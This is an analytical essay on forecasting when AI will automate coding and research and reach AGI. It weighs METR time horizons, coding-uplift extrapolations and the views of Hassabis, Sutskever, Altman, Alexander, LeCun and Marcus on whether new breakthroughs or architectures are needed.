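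The original anchor is the time horizon. In Kokotajlo's judgment, an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, at 80% reliability. The 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026, which left 9.4 doublings. These would take until the middle of 2029 at four months each, or until the autumn of 2031 at seven months each.

These dates assume that the doublings keep a steady pace, but Eli Lifland thinks there is a 90% chance that they will get easier. He gave his reasons in episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. An AI that beat the best humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches, so he argues that the doublings must come faster at some point. He also thinks that moving from hundred-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than moving from one minute to five, because an AI that can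 plan and correct its mistakes over a century has little left to learn.

The date can move much earlier if each doubling is faster than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the 9.4 doublings take about 25 months instead of 37.5, which gives May 2028. The horizon then becomes infinite after 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on adds up to 40. If each doubling takes 99% as long as the one before, the 9.4 doublings take 36 months, only 1.5 months less than if every doubling took the same time.

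The data do not settle which is right. METR found that steady doubling fitted the results for models released up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The pace has been faster since 2024, as Lifland would expect, but a one-time gain from reinforcement learning would look the same. He regards the shape of the curve and the required horizon as the method's two main weaknesses, since people disagree wildly about both.

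The second anchor, coding uplift, is the factor by which AI speeds up the programmers at a leading company. The modellers give it the most weight. The third anchor is the leading company's yearly revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from some 40 benchmarks. The modellers guess what such a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computation a company uses to serve customers.

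### The uplift calculation

In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2x. A speed-up of 1x would mean that AI made no difference, so the quantity that grows is the excess over 1, and he thought it was doubling every five months. He took 20x as the level of an Automated Coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

months needed = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21

Twenty-one months after August 2026 is May 2028.

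All three inputs are uncertain. A METR study of programmers found a speed-up of only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's own staff reported an average of 4x in April 2026, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. Taken literally, those answers mean that the speed-up in excess of 1x doubled every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, was ahead of the company's long-run trend. The full model does not take the required speed-up as an input, and in the median case it produces 32x.

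| Inputs | Speed-up now | Excess doubles every | Speed-up required | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's answers | 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 | May 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| Higher requirement | 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Growth half as fast | 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 | Early 2030 |
| METR's lowest figure | 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | Spring 2030 |
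| All three cautious inputs | 1.04x | 10 months | 32x | 96 | August 2034 |

The doubling time matters most because it multiplies everything else. The other inputs enter through a logarithm, so disagreements about them change the estimate less. Cutting today's excess 25-fold, from 1 to 0.04, adds less than two years, and raising the requirement from 20x to 32x adds less than four months.

The full model lets the doubling time change as AI takes over more of the research or as growth in computation slows. In November, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the speed-ups that staff report and projected that the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, would arrive in mid-2028. They warned that such reports may be too optimistic.

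### From automated coding to automated research

Writing code is only part of AI research. If programming takes half the time in a project and the rest takes as long as before, even instant programming would only double the project's speed. Researchers also have to choose a direction, pick the experiments worth running and learn from the results. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste, and the second stage of its model estimates how long AI will take to match the best human researcher's.

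In the third stage AI improves itself. Better taste yields more progress from each experiment, which produces a better AI with better taste. But good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, even with a fixed stock of chips. Otherwise the acceleration fades until the company can get more computation. In August the group lowered its estimate of how fast this stage could go, because it had forgotten that a company must retrain its models before they benefit from a better algorithm.

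Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of chips would stop the process. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that the doubled pace reported in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rules out the view that extra research labour is almost useless without extra chips. Davidson thinks it does not rule out the more plausible view that the shortage will start to slow progress later.

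The step from superb AI researcher to AGI is the weakest part of the forecast. The modellers call their conversion of research ability into general ability "very rough", so their AGI dates are mainly forecasts of automated AI research, with an estimate added for this last step.

### Clean tasks and half-reliability

METR warns against reading its horizons as a forecast of when AI will take people's jobs. Its tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, but most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. AI agents do worse on messier work. METR also times people who are new to each task, like freelancers on their first day. Wiblin suggests that an employee who knew the code well might need as little as a tenth of the time.

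On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts help only with the mixed group, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a second try will usually fix a failure. A company can't dismiss its programmers while its AI always fails at a third of their work.

These objections are correct, but they delay the forecast less than one might expect. If the true horizons are a tenth of METR's, AI is 3.3 doublings further behind, which adds 13 months at the recent pace. Requiring high reliability adds a longer delay. On METR's curve, with b equal to 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 24 minutes. Reaching 99% on 40-hour tasks would take 6.6 more doublings, or a little over two years, assuming that high reliability improves at the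 same pace as the 50% horizon. METR expects this because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, but it would need many more tasks to check.

A more serious objection concerns the pace of progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on the work that AI does inside those companies. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the factor of 33 stayed constant, it would delay the forecast by five doublings, or about twenty months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If this slower growth at real work continues, the delay would be longer than twenty months. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a trend, but the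 data cover the kind of work that an Automated Coder would have to do.

A plausible reason for a difference in pace is that companies can check answers automatically in programming and mathematics, and so can apply reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's November update also had to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. Wiblin sees no public evidence on how far training on checkable problems improves performance on other kinds of work. If it helps only a little, companies could end up with models that are superhuman at programming but mediocre at directing a research programme.

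### Limits on data and computation

Pretraining needs more text as models grow, but the supply of human-written text is limited. Companies can add model-generated text. Reinforcement learning instead requires problems and ways to check the answers. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms and does not model it separately. Lifland doubts this assumption holds where companies cannot fully rely on synthetic data, so he makes his forecast somewhat later.

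One way growth in computation may slow involves reinforcement learning, which started as a small part of training. A company that uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold by moving to an even split, but after that it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the faster trend, lists a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as one of several possibilities and plots a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. METR's November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, shows no slowdown so far.

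The other limit is the supply of chips. AI companies have been able to expand faster than the chip industry by taking over production that used to go into phones, games and other computers. According to Wiblin, by 2030 they will be absorbing a huge share of the world's chips and memory, and growth will have to come mostly from new factories. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also expect training computation and research staff to grow more slowly.

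A slowdown around 2030 would delay the later forecasts most. Suppose the doubling time in the uplift calculation becomes twice as long at the start of that year. Kokotajlo's medians still give May 2028, because the Automated Coder arrives before the slowdown. With all three cautious inputs, the date moves from August 2034 to the spring of 2039. Someone unsure which inputs are right should therefore give a substantial chance to the next few years and to a long tail of later dates, with less in between than a steady trend would suggest.

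### Allowing for a missing ability

A trend in test results can't rule out that present models lack something essential. If AI research requires the kind of learning people do over months on the job, and METR's tasks do not, the time horizon could keep doubling and the gap might not show until a company tried to replace its researchers with AI. Kokotajlo himself takes continual learning and data efficiency seriously as gaps, but thinks it plausible that AI will reach human level at both within a few years.

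This view has some support from past progress. People have repeatedly predicted that progress would stop at a particular obstacle and been wrong, so their next prediction deserves less trust. However, the obstacles already overcome were probably the easier ones, so how easily they were overcome is weaker evidence about those that remain.

The modellers deal with this mostly by adjusting the model's dates by hand. In December 2025 the model, with Lifland's inputs, gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder, but he published mid-2032. He also moved the 90% date from 2062 to 2085. Besides data, his main reason was that the model probably had mistakes and limitations he did not know about. He had made a similar correction to the group's previous model, from December 2028 to 2030, and thought the later date had held up better. In August 2026 his colleague Brendan Halstead lowered the model's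 chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

Kokotajlo changed almost nothing. The three anchors had produced nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three from his impressions of the same few models, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be. All three would also fail to account for an ability that matters only once AI has to manage without human researchers. Lifland's and Halstead's corrections allow for that possibility, but neither man has a way to calculate how large the allowance should be.

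## The view that a few more breakthroughs will do it

Many people who think today's language models lack something essential still have fairly short timelines, because they expect researchers to find what is missing. Their reasoning, which they seldom write out in full, runs roughly like this:

1. The human brain is a physical object with general intelligence, so general intelligence is physically possible.
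2. AI has advanced through a series of new methods.
3. When one method stalled, another took over.
4. More people and more computation are now searching for the next method than ever before.
5. So researchers will find the remaining steps.

The conclusion gives no date. If it means "eventually", it is hard to deny, barring a catastrophe or a lasting ban. It supports a short timeline only if it means "within ten or twenty years", and the premises provide much weaker support for that reading.

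### What Hassabis and Sutskever expect

Demis Hassabis said in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He thought they would concern continual learning, memory, long-term planning and more efficient use of the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. He allowed that scaling up existing ideas might provide all of these, but leaned towards thinking that something new would be needed. He was sure that large pretrained models would be a key component of AGI, and his only question about them was whether AGI would need anything else.

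Hassabis therefore expects additions to language models, not a replacement for them. He cites as precedents DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a program that searches through possible moves, and AlphaZero, which learned board games from scratch. He thinks such methods might help with continual learning, though he concedes that games are far easier than the real world.

Hassabis's estimate of one or two breakthroughs is loose. In the same interview he called world models, internal representations that let a system predict what will happen, essential, and he wanted AGI to control a body as well as people do. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him elsewhere naming reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and consistency across tasks. One advance could supply several of these, since a model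 that kept learning would presumably also remember better. But the number depends on how one groups the missing abilities, so "one or two" is probably best read as an impression that AGI is fairly near.

The impression is more striking because Hassabis sets such a high standard for AGI. He wants a system that could invent a theory like general relativity or found a new genre of art, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. His expected date moved closer during 2026, and he told Axios in May that this reflected growing confidence in the industry's technical path (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). So it is possible to believe that breakthroughs are still missing and hold one of the shorter timelines. DeepMind also expects new methods to keep mattering once AGI exists. *What comes after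 AGI?* (Tim Genewein, 2026) lists paradigm shifts among four routes from AGI to superintelligence.

Hassabis also has a commercial reason to stress invention, since Google would be well placed if he is right about its importance. Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution* transcribes an interview in which he credits Google's research groups with about 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI. He also says that scaling still yields good gains, though slightly smaller than at first, and that laboratories able to invent new algorithms will gain an advantage.

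Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, puts more weight on new ideas. At a conference in December 2024, he said that pretraining in its familiar form would end because computers keep improving but there is only one internet to learn from. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that the field was now returning to research with much bigger computers. He saw the main gap as models generalising far worse than people. He expected a system that learns as well as a human to arrive in 5 to 20 years. Investors have backed him heavily. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* puts his company's valuation at $32 billion, with about 20 employees and no revenue.

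### Altman's bet on a new architecture

In February 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke at TreeHacks, a student programming event at Stanford. The interviewer asked which area of AI now looked as undervalued as OpenAI had in 2016. Altman bet that there was another architecture to find that would be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs", and said that AI models were finally smart enough to help find it.

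In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this as an admission that AGI requires such a discovery. He contrasted it with Altman's statement fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and saw it as a sign that insiders were losing faith in pure scaling.

In the same talk, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), Altman told second-year students that they would graduate into a world with AGI, which means by about mid-2028. He also described the results of scaling as "miracle after miracle", and he did not say that AGI requires a new architecture. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was blunter about text models in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, saying "it is going to go to AGI".

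Marcus is right that Altman does not regard the transformer as the final architecture. But a better architecture could exist even if the transformer is enough to reach AGI. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the training budget, so a second gain of that kind could save an enormous amount of computation without being necessary for AGI. Altman's remark is evidence that OpenAI's head expects a large discovery, but not that AGI depends on one.

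### Kurzweil's stacked curves

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave the argument from successive designs its best-known form in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that a technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, so its progress follows an S-shaped curve. As progress in one technology slows, people put more effort into a successor, and in his account the successive curves add up to exponential growth. His main example was the amount of calculation that $1,000 could buy, which had grown since about 1900 through five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

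For example, suppose each technology adds 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 doublings of performance over five successive years and then stops, and a new technology starts every three years.

| Year | From A | From B | From C | Total doublings that year | Total if C starts three years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | | | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | | | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | | 3 | 3 |
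| 6 | | 3 | | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | | | 3 | 3 | 0 |

From the third year on, performance doubles exactly three times a year, an eightfold increase, although no single technology grows steadily. Someone who plotted only the total would see a straight line on a logarithmic scale and might never notice the uneven growth of the individual technologies.

The smoothness depends entirely on when each technology starts. If C starts in year 10, growth slows to zero by year 9 and then takes another three years to recover its old pace. Even if every later technology follows on schedule after C, performance stays nine doublings, or 512-fold, below the original line. After four years of steady growth from two successive technologies, an observer at the end of year 6 could not tell whether a third was about to arrive, because the last two columns are identical up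 to that point.

Kurzweil's case is strongest for computer hardware, where relays and microchips do the same job and can be compared by calculations per dollar. AI before deep learning has no equivalent measure. A 1980s expert system that diagnosed infections and a chess program of the same period were good at different things, and neither was a weaker version of a chatbot. We therefore can't plot these methods on a single curve to check whether progress was smooth.

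### Starting where language models stall

In the Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that even if language models stop short of AGI, extrapolating their progress may still give about the right date for it. He addresses people who dismiss AGI as remote because it needs a new paradigm, and he also estimates the wait from how long ago earlier breakthroughs happened.

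Alexander reasons that companies will not risk a new paradigm while adding computation to the old one still improves results. If language models stop improving, he expects the companies to spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already have, then run whichever works in their data centres. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time went into scaling up, which nobody would have to repeat. Progress would then resume where language models had stopped, and at the same rate.

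The claim is plausible for a successor that can use the same text and the same chips, because a company could adopt it without discarding much of what it has built. Several candidates exist. Dubach describes Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which replaces attention with a method that needs less computation in three of every four layers, and LLaDA, which starts from noise and refines a whole passage instead of writing one token after another. LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, matched a conventional model of the same size.

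A successor that learned mainly from video or from acting in the world could reuse much less of the existing work. Developers would need new data and perhaps different chips. Dubach argues that the transformer beat its rivals because it ran well in parallel on graphics processors, and that a design with twice the benchmark score but a third of the running speed would lose. A better design could therefore remain impractical for years until suitable hardware exists, as happened with neural networks.

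Alexander's estimate of a "few months" also depends on companies being able to tell quickly which alternative is best. Small experiments may mislead them, since some designs show their advantage only at large scale. If companies had to train each serious candidate at that scale, the search could easily take a few years.

The availability of computation also doesn't explain why the *rate* would stay the same. The latest new method on Alexander's list, the extended reasoning that models began to do in 2024, arrived before the old method had clearly stalled, and METR's time horizons have grown faster since. The timing supports him on delay, but the faster growth suggests that a change of method can alter the pace, and the next change may not increase it.

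### What the brain proves

The first premise is the most secure. One could reject it by claiming that the brain does something no computer can, but there is little evidence for that. Hassabis said in an interview, transcribed in Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*, that nobody has yet found anything in the universe that is non-computable.

Still, a working example proves only that the thing can exist. The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, yet engineers have been trying to build a fusion power station since the 1950s. Even an exact description of the goal may not help much. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, discusses AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that does as well as possible on average across all computable tasks. Marcus Hutter had worked it out by 2005. No computer can run it, and the report acknowledges that a large gap remains between the theory and how people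 build AI.

Defenders can reply that the brain also shows that much more efficient ways of learning must exist, since it runs on about 20 watts and a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model is trained on. Alexander also uses the brain to narrow the search. Because the brain is a neural network, he expects AGI to be one too, and probably to use deep learning. If so, the missing steps are fairly close to what researchers already know. Both replies make it more likely that a determined search will succeed, but the hundreds of millions of years that evolution took to produce the brain are not a useful guide to how long people will need.

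### A history that leaves out the failures

Alexander's landmarks on the way to modern language models are neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer network in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and extended reasoning in 2024. They look like steady progress towards the present because he chose them in hindsight.

An expert writing in 1985 would have predicted a different path to general intelligence, probably one based on logic and hand-written rules. Japan's government had started its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers for that kind of AI, and wound it down about a decade later without achieving the revolution it had hoped for. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense as formal rules, which took decades of work and did not produce general intelligence. A fair estimate of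 how often promising new methods lead to further progress would include both projects.

Past failures don't show that AGI is impossible, because only one line of research needs to succeed. If a hundred groups try different things and ninety-nine fail, the field still advances. But the failures do give reason to doubt predicted dates, because they show that experts often could not tell which method would work, and that large, well-funded efforts could spend ten years on the wrong one.

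Choosing AI as the example is a second kind of selection. In some fields, no new curve followed the last one. Airliners moved from propellers to jets in the 1950s, and from 1976 Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound. It stopped flying in 2003, and passengers today travel no faster than they did in the 1960s. Engineers had found the next technology, but too few people would pay for it. AI is in a better position because demand for cheaper and more capable models is very large, but Concorde shows that a new technology does not always replace the old one.

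### How long the stalls lasted

Another method usually took over in the end, but on Alexander's list, 43 years separate the multi-layer network from modern deep learning. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published an influential critique of simple neural networks in 1969, and interest did not properly revive until 1986, when researchers popularised backpropagation, the method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error. Meanwhile, AI as a whole went through two "winters", when funders lost patience for years at a time. Britain cut its support after a critical government report in 1973, and the market for expert systems and their specialised computers collapsed in the late 1980s.

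Defenders of the argument have a strong answer, which is that computers were too slow during most of those years. Backpropagation was well known by 1986 and the LSTM dates from 1997, but researchers couldn't see what either was capable of until they had fast chips and large datasets. Today's laboratories have both, so they should recognise a good idea much sooner. They also have paying customers, which makes a complete collapse of funding less likely, and if investment did fall, the data centres would still be there.

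This answer considerably shortens the expected stall. But if the earlier waits were mostly for computation, there are few recorded cases in which the field lacked an idea, went looking for it and found it on demand. Someone who thinks continual learning needs a new idea, rather than more computation for an old one, therefore has little history from which to estimate the delay.

### How many people are really searching

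Alexander accepts that breakthroughs may get harder to find, but thinks growth in the number of researchers roughly cancels this out. *From AGI to ASI* is more cautious. It says that AI increasingly helps with research while each further advance takes more effort, and that early in the process it is hard to measure whether AI's help or the effort required is growing faster.

Small differences in how fast research effort grows greatly affect when breakthroughs arrive. Suppose each breakthrough takes twice as much work as the previous one. If research effort doubles every five years, breakthroughs keep coming every five years. If effort stops growing just after a breakthrough, the next takes about seven years and the one after that about fourteen.

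The number of AI researchers also overstates the effort going into finding a new paradigm, because most of them are improving transformers. Alexander himself says companies will not risk pursuing a new paradigm while scaling works. Sutskever complained to Patel that scaling had drawn everybody into doing the same thing, leaving more companies than ideas. If that is right, there may be fewer alternatives than Alexander assumes when companies need them.

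Some companies are looking for new architectures and ideas, and their work may be enough. Hassabis says that DeepMind pursues both scaling and entirely new designs as hard as it can, and Sutskever's company exists to look for new ideas. Early work can also need little computation. Sutskever pointed out that the experiments behind the transformer used no more than 64 graphics processors. A few hundred good researchers with modern machines might well find one or two missing breakthroughs within several years. If five or six remain, the timeline depends much more on continued growth in research effort, and Lifland and Kokotajlo already expect the growth in staff and computation to slow. In that case, AI would have to do much of the research itself.

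## The view that language models are the wrong foundation

Hassabis wants to add missing abilities to a large pretrained model. Other critics would build on something else because they think predicting text can't produce general intelligence, however well companies do it. Four of them have proposed alternatives in some detail. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on deep learning, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 award for work on reinforcement learning. Gary Marcus has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. François Chollet created ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test how well a system handles problems it has never seen.

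### LeCun and the physical world

LeCun left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In an April 2026 lecture, *World Models*, LeCun (2026) asked why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win mathematics medals but can't clear a dinner table, or learn to drive in the 20 hours that a 17-year-old needs. His answer is that language is simple and the physical world is messy, and that most of what people and animals know never gets put into words. LeCun (2024) had listed mathematics among language models' weaknesses in *Objective-Driven AI*, so his case has become narrower.

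LeCun also compares how much data a language model and a child take in. He estimates that a language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. By his figures, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, with optic nerves carrying about 2 million bytes a second, which makes 1.1 × 10^14 bytes, slightly more than the model. In 2024 he put the child's lead at fifty to one. Training sets have grown since then, but most of the change comes from his cutting his estimate of the optic nerve's data rate to a tenth of what it was. The comparison also treats all bytes alike, although one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, and children born blind learn to speak and reason without any visual data.

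Video is plentiful, but predicting what comes next, which works for text, works badly on it. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. Even a 10-by-10 image in which each pixel is either black or white has 2^100 versions, or about 10^30. A network that outputs one best guess instead tends to produce a blurry average of all the plausible frames.

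LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), he compares it to the law that predicts a gas's pressure from its temperature while ignoring where each molecule is. Training on video goes roughly like this:

1. An encoder network converts the visible part of a clip into a vector.
2. An encoder also converts the hidden part, such as the next second, into a vector.
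3. A predictor network takes the first vector and guesses the second.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the networks to bring the guess closer to its target.

The networks do not have to reproduce pixels. If the clip shows a car passing a tree, the encoder can keep the car's position and speed, which help with prediction, and drop the fluttering of the leaves, which is unpredictable. But the encoder could produce the same vector for every clip, in which case the predictor would always be right and the system would have learned nothing. Developers prevent this "collapse" by taking the target from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, or by adding a penalty when the vectors vary too little between clips.

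A joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) doesn't need a new network architecture. Meta built its video version, V-JEPA 2, from transformers. The novelty is in what the network learns to predict and the data it learns from.

To turn a JEPA into a world model, developers also give the predictor an action, and it predicts the state that would follow. A robot can then plan by trying out a sequence of actions in the model, measuring how far the predicted result is from the goal, and adjusting the actions to shrink that distance. After each real action, it observes the new state and replans. LeCun says that agents based on language models have no such way to predict the effects of their actions. This is slightly overstated, since some models write out several plans and compare them before acting. In his conversation with Manyika, he grants that some systems generate many candidates and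 pick the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search.

The results so far are promising but small. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on a million hours of video and then on fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. Afterward, the model could direct a robot arm to pick up and move objects in unfamiliar laboratories. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, reports an October study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero found that a small model represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size. But Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), which puts AMI Labs' funding at $1.03 billion, describes work by researchers close to LeCun showing that current JEPA models are still brittle.

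Such efficiency would matter a great deal for robots, but it matters less for AGI as many forecasters define it. The Forecasting Research Institute counts only mainly non-physical occupations, so language models could meet its definition without being able to do physical work. To rule that out, LeCun would have to show that office work or AI research also depends on the kind of world model he is building, but his examples are nearly all physical.

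LeCun rejects the term AGI because he considers human intelligence highly specialised, but he has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes his forecast that within five years researchers might, "at the very best", be convinced that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence, which implies that reaching it would take until some time after spring 2031. In *EP20* (2025), a podcast interview, he says the hardest problem is reaching the intelligence of a dog, so a robot with a dog's common sense should shorten his timeline far more than an AI system winning another mathematics medal.

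### Whether errors must compound

LeCun also has a mathematical argument against any model that writes one token after another. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If e is the same at every step, does not depend on earlier steps, and no later token can repair the damage, then

chance that an answer of n tokens is correct = (1 − e)^n

For e = 1% and n = 100, this is 0.99^100, or about 37%, the same as for a 100-step job done with 99% accuracy at each step. For 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, it is 0.004%. Better training can make e smaller, but cutting it tenfold only allows answers to be ten times as long before the probability falls to the same level. In 2024 LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this problem without a major redesign, and PPC Land reports that he was still calling such models "doomed" in September 2025.

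The algebra is correct, so whether the argument holds depends on its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists these as a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery from errors. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

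The error rate varies from token to token, because grammar or the words just before nearly determine many of them. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement that only about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If only those tokens carry the 1% risk of error, the chance that a 100-token answer is correct rises from 37% to 91%. That chance still decays exponentially with length, though eleven times more slowly, unless the number of these tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does but have not measured it.

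Errors also depend on one another, and at first this made results worse than LeCun's formula predicts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then fed them one word per turn and asked for a running total. The models had the plan and the knowledge they needed, so they could fail only in execution. The best open model, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first turn but fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in earlier turns, accuracy in later turns dropped, even for larger models. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this drop. One of them, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

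Recovery changes the mathematics most. Suppose that a model which has gone wrong has a probability r of getting back on track at each later step, for instance because a test fails and it corrects its code. The chance that it is on track after n steps becomes

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)^n

With r = 0 this is LeCun's formula. With any larger r, the second term fades away and the first remains, so success levels off instead of falling to zero. These are the results for e = 1%:

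| Steps | No recovery | r = 1% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 91% |

Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to the success rates of real systems at different lengths. Which formula fits better probably depends on the task. To recover from an error, a model needs a sign that something is wrong, such as a failed test, and must be able to undo the error. An agent that sends confidential files to the wrong customer can't take them back, so LeCun's formula may be about right for irreversible actions.

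Developers can also stop errors before they spread. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system sampled several answers for each move and chose among them by vote. If each sample is wrong 0.1% of the time, a run without voting has practically no chance of finishing without an error. If an answer needs three votes to be chosen and the samples err independently, a wrong move is chosen only about once in 100 million steps, and the whole run succeeds 99% of the time. The puzzle suits this method unusually well because every move is small and the plan is known in advance.

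Two papers from 2026 give LeCun partial support. *LEAD* (2026) finds that scaling makes single steps more accurate but doesn't by itself stop errors from compounding, and that long tasks have to be broken into parts. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) derives exponential decay for one long run under idealised assumptions, and shows that splitting the run into segments with resets suppresses this decay. A bare model does tend to degrade over a single long run, but reasoning training and a program that divides up the work can remedy this without the redesign LeCun thought necessary.

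Errors can also build up in LeCun's own design, because when it plans, it feeds each predicted state back into the world model to predict the next. He deals with this by having the system replan after each action and make long-range predictions in less detail, which are also forms of correction and division.

### Marcus and rules that hold for every case

Marcus argues that neural networks learn from examples without reliably learning the rule behind them. Since around 2000 he has illustrated this with a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones. Every even binary number ends in 0, so the network learns to put 0 in the last place, and when it gets 1111 it outputs 1110. A person who sees the same examples concludes that the output equals the input and copies odd numbers just as easily. A programmer would write this rule as f(x) = x, where the variable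 x can stand for anything.

Transformers can copy strings they have never seen, because attention can move information from one position to another whatever the token is. Marcus now points to longer procedures that language models fail at, such as the Towers of Hanoi. Sinha and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to errors in execution, since the models start out following the correct plan. That explanation seems more likely now that a language model has made a million moves with the help of a voting scheme. But Marcus could fairly answer that a system that had the rule wouldn't need voting to follow it.

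He proposes a hybrid, usually called neurosymbolic AI. Neural networks would handle perception and informed guessing, while a symbolic part would store facts explicitly and apply rules to them. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solves geometry problems this way. A language model suggests an extra point or line to draw, and a rule-based program derives what follows from it.

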